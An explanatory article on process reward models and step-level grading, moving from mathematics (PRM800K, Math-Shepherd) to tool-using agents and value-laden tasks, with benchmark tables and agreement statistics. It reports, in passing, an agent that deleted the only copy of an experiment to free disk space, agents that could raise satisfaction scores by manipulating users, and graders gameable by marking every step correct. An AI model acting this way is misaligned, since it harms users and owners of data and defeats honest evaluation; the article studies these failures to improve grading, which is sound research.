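# Step-level correctness labels beyond mathematics: agentic and value-laden tasks

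## How step labels work in mathematics, and what they rely on

A step label is a grade attached to one intermediate step of an AI model's work, such as a line of algebra or a single command to a computer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning one step at a time. To improve that reasoning, people can grade only the final result, which takes less work, or grade every step, which takes more work but shows where an attempt went wrong. Researchers developed step grading for language models largely on mathematics problems, in 2022 and 2023. Others have since applied it in other fields, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists versions for computer code, machine translation, medical reasoning, robotics and web navigation. It is less clear whether a grade on a web agent's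 click means the same thing as a grade on a line of algebra, and the answer depends on what people assume when they grade algebra.

### Grading the answer and grading the steps

Take the equation 3(x − 2) = 12, and suppose that a model makes three attempts at it.

| | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 3x − 6 = 12 | 3x − 2 = 12 | 3x − 2 = 12 |
| Line 2 | 3x = 18 | 3x = 14 | 3x = 18 |
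| Line 3 | x = 6 | x = 14/3 | x = 6 |
| Final answer | right | wrong | right |
| First wrong line | none | line 1 | line 1 |

Each line is a step, and the three lines of an attempt make up its trajectory. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a database. For an agent, a step is usually one message or one tool call, and the trajectory also includes whatever the environment returns. A prefix is the part of a trajectory up to and including a given step.

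Attempts A and C match the answer key, x = 6, and B does not. But in attempt C the model multiplied only the x by 3, then made a slip in line 2 that happened to cancel the error. A grader who reads the lines rejects both B and C and can point to where each went wrong.

Developers use grades of either kind to train another model, called a reward model, to predict what the grader would decide. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether the whole attempt succeeded, while a process reward model (PRM) predicts the step labels. In the usual form, set out by Zheng and colleagues, a PRM takes the problem and a prefix as input and produces a number r between 0 and 1. Training penalises the PRM by −log r if the latest step is labelled "correct" and by −log(1 − r) if it is labelled "incorrect", so a confident mistake is penalised far more than a hesitant one. The PRM needs the whole prefix because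 a step's correctness depends on the steps before it. For example, 3x = 18 follows from the earlier steps in attempt A but not in attempt C.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy model, which writes the steps, makes N attempts at a problem, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. An ORM that had learned exactly whether a final answer matches the answer key would give attempts A and C the same score, whereas a PRM should prefer A.

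### The first comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of grading on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. Human labellers saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step qualified if it contained incorrect information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The researchers counted all earlier steps as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning the data, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

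They measured final-answer error and reasoning error. Final-answer error is the share of problems on which the model's answer was wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which labellers found at least one wrong step, as they would in attempt C above. In each row below, the policy model made 96 attempts per problem.

| Training of the policy model | Method of choosing among attempts | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
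|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

A policy model trained only on final answers got nearly as many of them right as one trained to imitate worked solutions, but its reasoning error was higher, at 19.8% against 11.4%. In one example, the problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to reach the right answer of 12. The size of the gap in reasoning error is uncertain because raters often disagreed about solutions like this. If an error counted only when both raters saw it, the figures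 would be 7.9% and 4.8%; if one rater were enough, they would be 31.7% and 18.0%. The model trained on final answers had the higher reasoning error both with and without a reward model, which is some reassurance.

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of step labels, because they use the same policy model with different reward models. The difference is less than a percentage point on either measure. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. They suspect that checking the steps was easier for the ORM than working out the answer. (The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters and had far less data of its own, so the two were unlikely to differ much.) The researchers warned against generalising from this result. Wrong steps in a mathematics problem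 seldom lead to the right answer, so the outcome already provides much information about the steps.

### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. They finetuned their large models from the base GPT-4 model and used MATH, a collection of competition-style problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released their labels in 2023 as the dataset PRM800K, which remains the best-known example of human step grading.

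A labeller graded each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. Elsewhere the researchers describe the neutral grade more loosely, as a place for ambiguous steps such as a subtly misleading line or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. They leave the decision about ambiguity to whoever uses the PRM, who can count neutral steps as right or as wrong.

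Labellers saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a worked solution, which the researchers feared would bias them towards a single path. Uesato and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they asked labellers to write corrected steps. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even though the model was partway through a different, valid approach.

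Before the main phase, the researchers had each candidate grade 30 screening problems and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' grades at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 check problems into each round of labelling and removed labellers whose work fell too far in quality. The raw collection holds 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels remain after excluding quality-control items and steps that labellers could not complete, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

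Most of those solutions were deliberately selected rather than sampled at random. Over ten rounds, the researchers scored new solutions with their best PRM so far and sent labellers the ones that scored high but ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In this phase, 13.2% of the solutions ended correctly, although labellers graded 74.1% of the steps as correct.

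One annotated solution in the *PRM800K* data repository (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows how the labelling worked. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the model's solution has 16 steps. The first step restates the problem and the second is a plan to factor both numbers; the labeller rated both 0, for neutral. The third step incorrectly factors 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which equals 320,000, and the labeller rated it −1. The labeller also graded four alternative versions of the third step and then stopped, leaving the other 13 steps ungraded. The task took a little over four and a half minutes.

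Step grading stopped at the first error by design, which keeps the comparison with answer-key grading simple. Both methods show whether a solution is correct, and step grading adds only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. Stopping there also saves labour, because without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to look for its first mistake anyway.

To compare whole solutions, the researchers needed one number for each. They multiplied the PRM's probabilities for the steps:

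score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the PRM's estimate of the probability that step i is correct. Because labelling ended at the first error, the PRM learned to judge each step assuming that all earlier ones were right. Multiplying these conditional probabilities therefore gives the probability that every step is right. For attempt A above, values of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 would give a score of 0.94. For attempt C, a value of 0.05 on the first line would keep the score at or below 0.05 whatever came after. The score also depends on length. A solution whose steps all receive 0.98 scores about 0.67 if it has 20 steps and about 0.30 if it has 60.

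On 500 MATH problems held out from training, with up to 1,860 attempts per problem, the PRM picked an attempt with the right answer 78.2% of the time. The ORM did so 72.4% of the time, and taking the most common answer was right 69.6% of the time. The PRM's lead grew with the number of attempts. The researchers also tested both reward models on new examinations in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 attempts per question, where the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%. (The paper's text gives 224 questions for this test, but its table gives 234, which matches the sum of the table's rows.) On the calculus questions, the ORM scored 68.9%, below the 80.0% achieved by taking the most common answer. These scores come from an earlier generation of models, so only the gap between the two ways of grading still matters.

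That gap is hard to interpret because the ORM had trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, chosen at random, while the PRM had trained on hard cases picked out for labellers. To remove the difference, Lightman and colleagues trained small models on identical solutions, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every quantity of data. An ORM also did better when its training solutions were judged by the large PRM rather than the answer key, which the researchers attributed to solutions like attempt C. In their view, the apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues arises because a small number of step labels gives similar results to a large number of outcome labels, and step labels do better once there are enough of them. That is plausible, since Lightman and colleagues had 75,000 labelled solutions and Uesato and colleagues had 1,560,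 though the studies also differ in model and in the difficulty of the problems.

In both the large and the small experiments, Lightman and colleagues scored a PRM by the final answers it selected, which measures the accuracy of its step judgements only indirectly. They did not train the policy model against the PRM, so their claim that grading steps is the safer way to train a model went untested. They also wrote that "It is unknown how broadly these results will generalize beyond the domain of math". OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the work, repeats the sentence.

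### Four conditions that mathematics meets

These labels are trustworthy largely because of the subject matter. Mathematics problems of this kind meet four conditions: graders share a standard of correctness; each step is already correct or incorrect when the model writes it; everything needed to judge it is on the page; and an attempt is sound exactly when every step is. An agent's work might fail to meet any of these conditions. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails, and the agent can search the order database, issue refunds and edit records.

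Two people who disagree about whether 3(x − 2) equals 3x − 2 can settle it by algebra. Uesato and colleagues needed labellers who could do this reliably, and admitted only 21 of 91 candidates. After they also dropped the less consistent labellers, agreement on the location of the first error was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers note that this figure is slightly inflated because they had filtered the labellers on the same problems. On solutions that ended in the right answer, raters still agreed 87% of the time about whether the whole trace was sound, but kappa fell to 0.34. The fall may partly reflect that raters who pass most solutions often agree by chance, but the researchers attribute it to errors being subtler when they leave the answer intact. Even in grade-school arithmetic, agreement was therefore weakest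 on solutions where checking the final answer would not reveal an error.

Suppose a customer of the shop asks to return a coat three days after the deadline because her father was in hospital, and the agent grants the refund. Two graders who know all the facts may still disagree, one calling the refund a sensible use of discretion and the other a breach of the shop's written rules. A task is value-laden when judging its steps means deciding what is fair or permissible as well as what is true. Screening labellers for agreement with the researchers' grades helped with PRM800K, but it would not help in the same way here. Such screening selects for skill when the researchers' grades are provably right, but when the grades express a view about leniency, it selects for people who share that view.

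The line 3x − 6 = 12 is correct as soon as the model writes it, and nothing later in the solution can change that, so a step in algebra gets the same grade in foresight and in hindsight. For real-world decisions the two grades can differ, and a grader has to choose between them. Ought (2022), a research organisation that argued early for supervising process, illustrated the distinction with an AI adviser on trades, product launches and hiring. The adviser's developers could train it towards actions that look good in hindsight, judged by business returns, or towards actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly. If the shop's agent deletes what seems to be a duplicate customer record, the step may look sensible that day but turn out a year later to have destroyed the only proof of a warranty. Labels assigned at those two times could conflict even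 if both were reasonable.

A related difficulty is that some steps cannot be undone. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if the model would have to undo it. In a written solution, the model can do that without harm by crossing out the line and going on, but the shop's agent cannot recall an e-mail that a customer has read.

A person grading a mathematics solution needs the problem, the steps and some knowledge of mathematics. An agent's trajectory, however, refers to things outside itself. If the agent tells a customer that it has checked with the warehouse and the coat is out of stock, a grader needs to see the tool calls to tell whether it checked, and even then has to trust that the stock database is accurate. The agent's reasons may matter too, because the same voucher offer, word for word, could be a fair apology or a way of buying a good satisfaction rating. Uesato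 and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not necessarily represent its internal reasoning, particularly where deception is possible. This hardly matters for the correctness of a derivation, because the algebra is right or wrong regardless of the model's internal reasoning.

PRM800K's labels depend most on the relation between the steps and the whole. If every line of a derivation follows from the earlier ones, the conclusion follows, and if one line does not, the derivation is unsound even when its answer is right. This equivalence lets a labeller stop at the first error and a developer multiply step probabilities. It could fail in both directions when the steps are an agent's actions. For example, a stranger might write to the shop about a parcel for "my sister". The agent looks up the order, confirms in one message that it has arrived, and in another mentions the collection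 point nearest to the recipient's home. A grader might pass each step separately, even though together they tell the stranger roughly where the recipient lives. Conversely, the agent may open the wrong order, notice the mistake, close it and handle the right one properly, so that the job is sound although one step was not. A labeller who stopped at the first error would never grade the recovery, and multiplying step probabilities would lower the whole trajectory's score for a harmless slip.

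### The answer key as an outside check

Apart from these four conditions, mathematics problems come with an answer key, a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the steps. PRM800K is a dataset of human judgements, yet Lightman and colleagues relied on the key at almost every stage. They used it to find convincing but wrong solutions to send to labellers, to help labellers catch their own errors, to produce training labels for the ORM, and to decide which reward model was better. According to the *PRM800K* repository, the answer-checking program is conservative, meaning it sometimes rejects correct answers, and it might also accept some incorrect ones. But such errors are few and easy to investigate. Math-Shepherd, a later method that estimates step labels by completing a problem many times from each step, uses no human graders and depends on the key even more.

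Some agent tasks have something like an answer key, such as a test that a piece of software must pass. The shop has no key for a well-handled complaint. It may have a customer-satisfaction score, but the agent can raise that score by means that a grader ought to reject. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues expect outcome labels and step labels to diverge outside mathematics. In a word problem, bad reasoning usually spoils the answer, so selecting for right answers also roughly selects for good steps. If an agent can raise reported satisfaction by manipulating users, selecting for high ratings can favour steps that a careful grader would mark as wrong.

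## Human labels on the steps of tool-using agents

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to PRM800K for agents, with about a hundredth as many labels. It contains 1,000 trajectories from tool-using agents, and human experts graded every message the agents wrote, 8,509 in all. Researchers use this benchmark mainly to test models as graders, by comparing a model's step labels with the human ones.

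The tasks come from four older benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, GAIA has research questions for an agent with web access, BFCL requires a series of tool calls over several turns, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service under written rules. Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each and ran five policy models on every task: two open Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.

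| Source | Successful trajectories (of 250) | Incorrect steps in successful trajectories | Correct steps in failed trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 161 | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| GAIA | 83 | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| BFCL | 102 | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| τ²-Bench | 126 | 8.0% | 47.3% |

In failed BFCL runs, nearly two-thirds of the messages were right, so an outcome label would misjudge many individual steps. The share of correct steps is also not a good measure of an agent. The smallest policy model, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so wrote fewer messages after its first mistake.

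### Three grades and a rule about later steps

The annotators graded each message +1, 0 or −1. A step earns +1 if it is factually correct and clearly advances the task, such as by calling the right tool, reducing uncertainty or correcting an earlier error. It earns 0 if it is reasonable but has little or unclear effect, such as a redundant restatement or a request to a valid web address that is down. It earns −1 if it is factually wrong or counterproductive, such as when the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence, breaks a rule it was given, or repeats a failed action without changing its approach.

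Under what Fan and colleagues call the error-propagation rule, a mistaken step gets −1, and so does every later step that depends on it, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to a part of the task that does not depend on it.

Suppose the online shop's written rules allow returns within 30 days of delivery and require the agent to check the date in the order database. A customer writes that her coat arrived last week and she wants to return it.

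| Step | What the agent does | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the order number | +1 | Gets information the task needs |
| 2 | Queries the order database, which times out | 0 | Reasonable attempt, outside failure |
| 3 | Tells the customer she can return the coat | −1 | Skips the required check |
| 4 | Asks if she prefers a refund or a voucher | −1 | Depends on step 3 |
| 5 | Correctly answers her question about opening hours | +1 | Does not depend on the error |
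| 6 | Queries the database again, finds that the coat arrived 45 days ago, and apologises for the mistake | +1 | Corrects the error |
| 7 | Offers a paid alteration, which the rules allow | +1 | Helps with what remains of the request |

A PRM800K labeller would have stopped at step 3 and left the recovery ungraded. Here the recovery earns credit, which suits agents better because they often work by trial and error. The drawback is that step 4 is no longer graded on its own. The question in that step is harmless in itself, but a grader has to decide what it depends on before grading it.

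Researchers disagree about whether an error should lower the labels of later steps. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, deliberately avoided this. Their grader, built at Microsoft for agents that browse the web, scores a trajectory on separate criteria so that one early obstacle does not lower the score for everything after it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, also labelled each step individually, in much longer runs of coding and computer-use agents, and errors still clustered. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. For agents working in a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Many steps straight after an error were therefore correct when judged individually, and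 the error-propagation rule would change some of their labels to −1.

### How well the annotators agreed

The annotators all had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had passed a qualifying test. Two of them labelled each trajectory independently, then resolved disagreements through discussion. Before discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767.

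Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most steps deserve the same grade. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share to expect by chance, given how often each person uses each grade. The published figures imply a pₑ of about 0.53, since (0.891 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) = 0.767. So the annotators achieved about three-quarters of the agreement that chance left open. The correction can be severe when one label dominates. In *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026), a person and a language model each decided which of 251 test questions to keep. They agreed on 250, but kappa was only 0.665 because they kept almost all of them.

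The annotators' kappa of 0.767 is respectable, but they may have agreed partly because they saw the same suggestions and followed them. Pilot studies had shown that people often disagreed about steps in complex tasks such as those from GAIA and τ²-Bench, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions, along with step labels from three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet), and told them to verify every step independently. PRM800K's labellers saw no worked solutions.

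To test this, a separate group relabelled 100 randomly chosen trajectories without seeing the model's suggestions. Their labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. If chance agreement was about the same as before, kappa was roughly 0.66. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions probably made the work easier rather than introducing much systematic bias. They may be right, but the test cannot separate the two effects, because removing the suggestions would lower agreement in either case. Knowing how often two people agree when neither has seen the suggestions would help.

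Other evidence suggests that the annotators did not simply copy the models' suggestions. Their final labels matched those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. When Fan and colleagues later tested models as graders, a Gemini model whose suggestions the annotators had never seen matched the human labels most closely.

Still, seeing a model's verdicts can change human labels. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge 106 web-browsing trajectories, then showed them the Microsoft grader's verdicts. Kappa between the annotators and the grader on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The annotators changed 16.6% of these judgements, nearly always from success to failure, after the grader pointed out a problem they had missed. Much of this was probably real correction, since an error in one screenshot among dozens is easy to overlook. But agreement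 is weaker evidence for the grader when the annotators have already seen its reasoning.

The error-propagation rule probably also raises the agreement figure. Two annotators who place an error at the same step will usually also give −1 to every step that depends on it, and each of those steps counts as another agreement. Measuring agreement on the location of the first mistake avoids this. Rahman and colleagues did so for software engineering and computer-use runs averaging about 30 steps, and found a kappa of 0.73, with 0.77 on whether there was a mistake at all. The corresponding figure from Uesato and colleagues, for grade-school mathematics, was 0.915.

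Agreement depends heavily on what annotators are asked. Two annotators of the web-browsing trajectories agreed less about how well the agent had worked (kappa 0.36 to 0.45) than about whether it had achieved the goal (0.53 to 0.57). These grades were for whole trajectories, so they do not contradict the figure from AgentProcessBench, but they suggest that the quality of an agent's work is harder to judge than its result. Agreement was higher in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), at 0.84 on a multi-rater version of kappa. Its annotators decided only whether an action was in line with the user's wishes or fell into one of three kinds of misalignment, and uninformative steps such as waiting or clicking on empty space had already been filtered out.

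*CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of human labels for agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that redundant actions are much harder to identify reliably than incorrect ones, and less harmful. It does not label every action.

Labelling agent trajectories is also slow. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators who reviewed errors flagged by a model needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service trajectory and about 30 for a trajectory in which the agent wrote code to analyse data. PRM800K has about 75,000 solutions, and reviewing that many trajectories once, at 20 minutes each, would take about 25,000 hours.

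### Models as graders

A model might do the grading if people are too slow. Fan and colleagues gave 20 models the full trajectories and a written version of the labelling rules. They measured step accuracy and first-error accuracy. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the model's label matched the human one. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the model and the human put their first −1 on the same step, or neither found an error. Selected results follow; "thinking" marks versions that reason at length before answering.

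| Grader | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking (2507 version) | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Step accuracy overstates how well models grade steps. Weighted by the number of steps, the published shares of human labels come to about 63% for +1, 32% for −1 and 5% for 0. A grader that marked every step +1 would score about 63%, higher than several of the models tested. First-error accuracy is more demanding, and it fell by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of trajectories.

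The best proprietary model and the best open one both gave +1 too often, the open one more so. Both did worst on neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. Fan and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the neutral grade itself. Whether a search was useful may depend on whether the agent later relies on what it found, so the evidence for the label arrives after the step. Under the written rules, however, the model should judge each step only on what was known at the time. A grader must therefore either guess at the usefulness of an exploratory search or read ahead and judge it with hindsight.

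*GPRM* (2026) takes the second approach. Its PRM scores a step by checking whether it is valid in itself, whether it still serves the goal, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. This could help with exploratory steps, but only once the trajectory is complete. To compare possible next steps while an agent is working, a developer would have to run the agent to the end of the task from each one, which takes a lot of compute in a simulation and may be impossible with real customers.

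The models in the table are no longer the newest, and few AgentProcessBench scores have been published for later ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports some, but only for small Qwen3 models. It introduced a training method called TIPS, in which a grader writes out its reasoning, labels every step and predicts the outcome, but is rewarded only for predicting the outcome correctly. The hope is that the grader will learn to check steps because this helps it predict. For one 4-billion-parameter model, first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. The same model's score on a mathematics benchmark for finding errors rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on a different measure, F1, which balances finding errors against passing sound solutions.

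The researchers explain the smaller gain by a looser link between steps and outcomes. They prove a lower bound on how much a grader's reasoning must reveal about the step labels:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome and R the model's state before it reasons. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is before the model reasons, and the second grows with the grader's error rate Pₑ as long as Pₑ is below one half. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when all the step labels are known. In mathematics it is close to zero, because a solution with no wrong steps has the right answer. But an agent can fail by leaving something out or gathering too little evidence, even if no single step is clearly wrong. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failures in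 their longer runs had no single decisive mistake.

They also tested six newer graders, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. These figures are not comparable with the 65.8% above, since the runs were longer and runs without mistakes did not count, but they show that newer models had not solved the problem. Some graders missed real failures while others marked correct runs as failures, so a bias towards leniency is common but not universal. In *TraceDance* (2026), a panel of model graders also tended to score agents' behaviour higher than human annotators did.

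Narrower grading has produced more encouraging results. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 used a detailed scoring rubric to grade 50 agent turns on four separate qualities. Its kappa with the averaged human scores was 0.851, compared with 0.874 among the three humans. Agreement was slightly lower on whether the agent had verified its results well enough, which *ClawTrack* describes as more subjective. Fifty turns is a small sample, and scoring a turn against a rubric is easier than finding where a long run went wrong. Still, the result suggests that asking for one overall grade is part of the difficulty.

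### Exploration and silent errors in data analysis

Two of these problems are easy to see in data analysis. An agent that writes code to analyse a file gets an error message when the code crashes, but no warning when the code runs and produces the wrong result. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how general-purpose PRMs, several of them trained on mathematics, handle both situations.

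In one example, an agent claimed to have drawn a map with a 5.5-kilometre zone of risk around proposed roads. The program saved the picture without an error, but the zone was missing, and the PRM marked the step correct. Qiu and colleagues call this a silent error, and a grader who reads only the code and the success message has little chance of catching it. In another example, an agent guessed a column name in a table and got an error message that it could use to find the right name. General PRMs often gave such steps very low scores even when the agent went on to the right answer. When a developer uses a PRM to decide which attempts to continue, these low scores can end attempts in which the agent is still learning how the data are laid out.

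As a result, the PRMs were worse than no PRM. Qiu and colleagues had a large Qwen3 model make several attempts at each task in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, and compared ways of choosing among the attempts.

| Method of choosing | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 34.66% | 37.11% | 38.00% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM (7 billion parameters) | 31.56% | 31.56% | 28.22% |
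| Qwen2.5-Math PRM (72 billion) | 30.22% | 31.33% | 29.11% |
| GenPRM (32 billion) | 32.66% | 33.11% | 34.22% |
| DataPRM (4 billion) | 37.11% | 39.77% | 40.89% |

With the two mathematics PRMs, accuracy fell when the number of attempts rose from 8 to 16, because more attempts gave them more chances to pick a wrong one that they scored highly. In mathematics, the field PRM800K covers, the PRM's lead instead grew with the number of attempts.

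DataPRM, the researchers' alternative, can run its own code to inspect the data before grading a step. It gives one of three grades: 1 for a correct step, 0 for an error the agent cannot recover from, and 0.5 for a mistake that produces useful feedback. Each change helped a little. With 16 attempts, a version that only reasoned in words reached 38.89%, one that could also run code in the agent's environment reached 39.77%, and adding the middle grade raised this to 40.89%. On a second benchmark of 78 scientific tasks, DataPRM never beat choosing the most common answer by more than two tasks. The training labels came mostly from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, working from examples that human experts had checked. In 100 spot checks, 86% of its labels were correct.

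The three datasets define the middle grade differently. In PRM800K a neutral step is correct but makes no progress. In AgentProcessBench it is reasonable but has little or unclear effect, and in DataPRM it contains a mistake. The wrong guess at a column name would be negative under PRM800K's definition and 0.5 under DataPRM's, and AgentProcessBench annotators might well disagree about it. A developer who pooled the datasets would train a PRM on contradictory labels.

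### Using step labels to choose an attempt

Imperfect labels can still be useful if they help a developer pick better attempts. In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues tested this with best-of-8 selection on GAIA questions. One method took the first attempt that a grader judged successful overall. Another ranked attempts by the share of steps the grader labelled +1. A combined method kept the attempts judged successful and used step labels to choose among them. For three of the graders, they also repeated the combined method with every step judged independently, without the error-propagation rule.

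| Grader | Outcome judgement only | Share of +1 steps only | Combined | Combined, steps judged independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% | |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% | 52.8% |

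(The paper lists these five models as generators, meaning the models that made the attempts. But it gives the same scores for three of them as "step evaluators", and a single figure for the most common answer applies to all five, so they appear to be graders of one shared set of attempts.)

Adding step labels to the outcome judgement improved the score of every grader. Qwen3-30B Thinking, which had the lowest score without them, gained the most, at 15.0 points. The thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 7.6 points and reached the best score. However, only three of the five graders using the combined method beat taking the most common answer, which was right 49.1% of the time. For Qwen3-30B Instruct, step labels alone did better than the combination. At least one of the eight attempts was right on 77.4% of questions, so even the best grader often failed to pick a correct answer when there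 was one.

The sample also seems small. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 53, which suggests that there were 53 questions. If so, the gain from 56.6% to 64.2% is four questions, and each gain of 1.9 points is one question.

The same caution applies to the error-propagation rule. Dropping it lowered the score of the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 by 13.2 points, or about seven questions, and Gemini's by about three questions, but raised the score of the plain version of DeepSeek-V3.2 by two questions. Fan and colleagues infer that the rule helps when a grader can reliably tell which later steps depend on an error. Their explanation fits the figures, but three graders are too few to establish it.

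Training on human labels may do more than prompting a general model. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter grader, Scout, on about 1,900 labelled trajectories. They found that if the grader's reward was the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones, it could score 0.5 by calling every step correct. Multiplying the two accuracies instead reduces that score to zero. When Scout then chose among agents' attempts, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on bioinformatics tasks. The modest gain in bioinformatics is the better guide to how far such labels transfer, because that field was absent from Scout's training.

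### Harm to the task and harm to other people

AgentProcessBench describes a −1 step as "incorrect or harmful", where "harmful" means harmful to the task's progress. Suppose a shop's last coat in a customer's size is on hold for someone else. The customer asks for it, and the shop's agent cancels the hold and sells it to her. If the shop's written rules do not mention holds, this step fits the definition of +1 because it is factually sound and completes the task. Under the instructions for model graders, a step even earns +1 when the agent carries out a user's specific instruction that departs from the overall objective. The scale does catch breaches of the rules in the agent's own instructions, but it protects the other shopper only if those rules cover holds.

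Rahman and colleagues similarly count a step as an error only if it takes the agent away from any path that could still solve the task. One of their agents ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project got built, and the run counted as solved. The researchers needed a separate safety audit to find such cases. It flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and three-quarters of them irreversible. That count is rough because it relied on model judges, which disagreed most on this point.

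Rosset and colleagues likewise check separately for side effects the user did not ask for, such as an extra item in a shopping basket, because success criteria written in advance cannot cover them all. In *CUARewardBench*, annotators considered harmful side effects when grading the whole trajectory but graded each step only on whether it contributed to success, so a PRM trained on those step labels would learn to score the cancelled hold as correct.

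## Labels estimated by replaying the task from each step

A developer can also estimate step labels without having anyone read the steps. The developer has a model complete the task several times from a given step and counts how many completions succeed. Steps that lead to success more often get higher labels. These rollout labels require computing time instead of human time, which is attractive for agents because their trajectories take people so long to grade. Researchers first developed the method on mathematics problems, where they could check completions against an answer key.

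### The Math-Shepherd method

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they take the prefix that ends with it and have a model, the completer, finish the solution N times. This gives N final answers, which they compare with the answer key. They then turn the count into a label in one of two ways:

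hard label = 1 if at least one of the N answers is correct, otherwise 0

soft label = (number of correct answers) / N

They sampled N = 8 completions from each step, so a ten-step solution takes 80. They used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as the completer and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained their PRM on the hard labels mainly for convenience, because a language model can learn to predict one of two special symbols without any change to its design.

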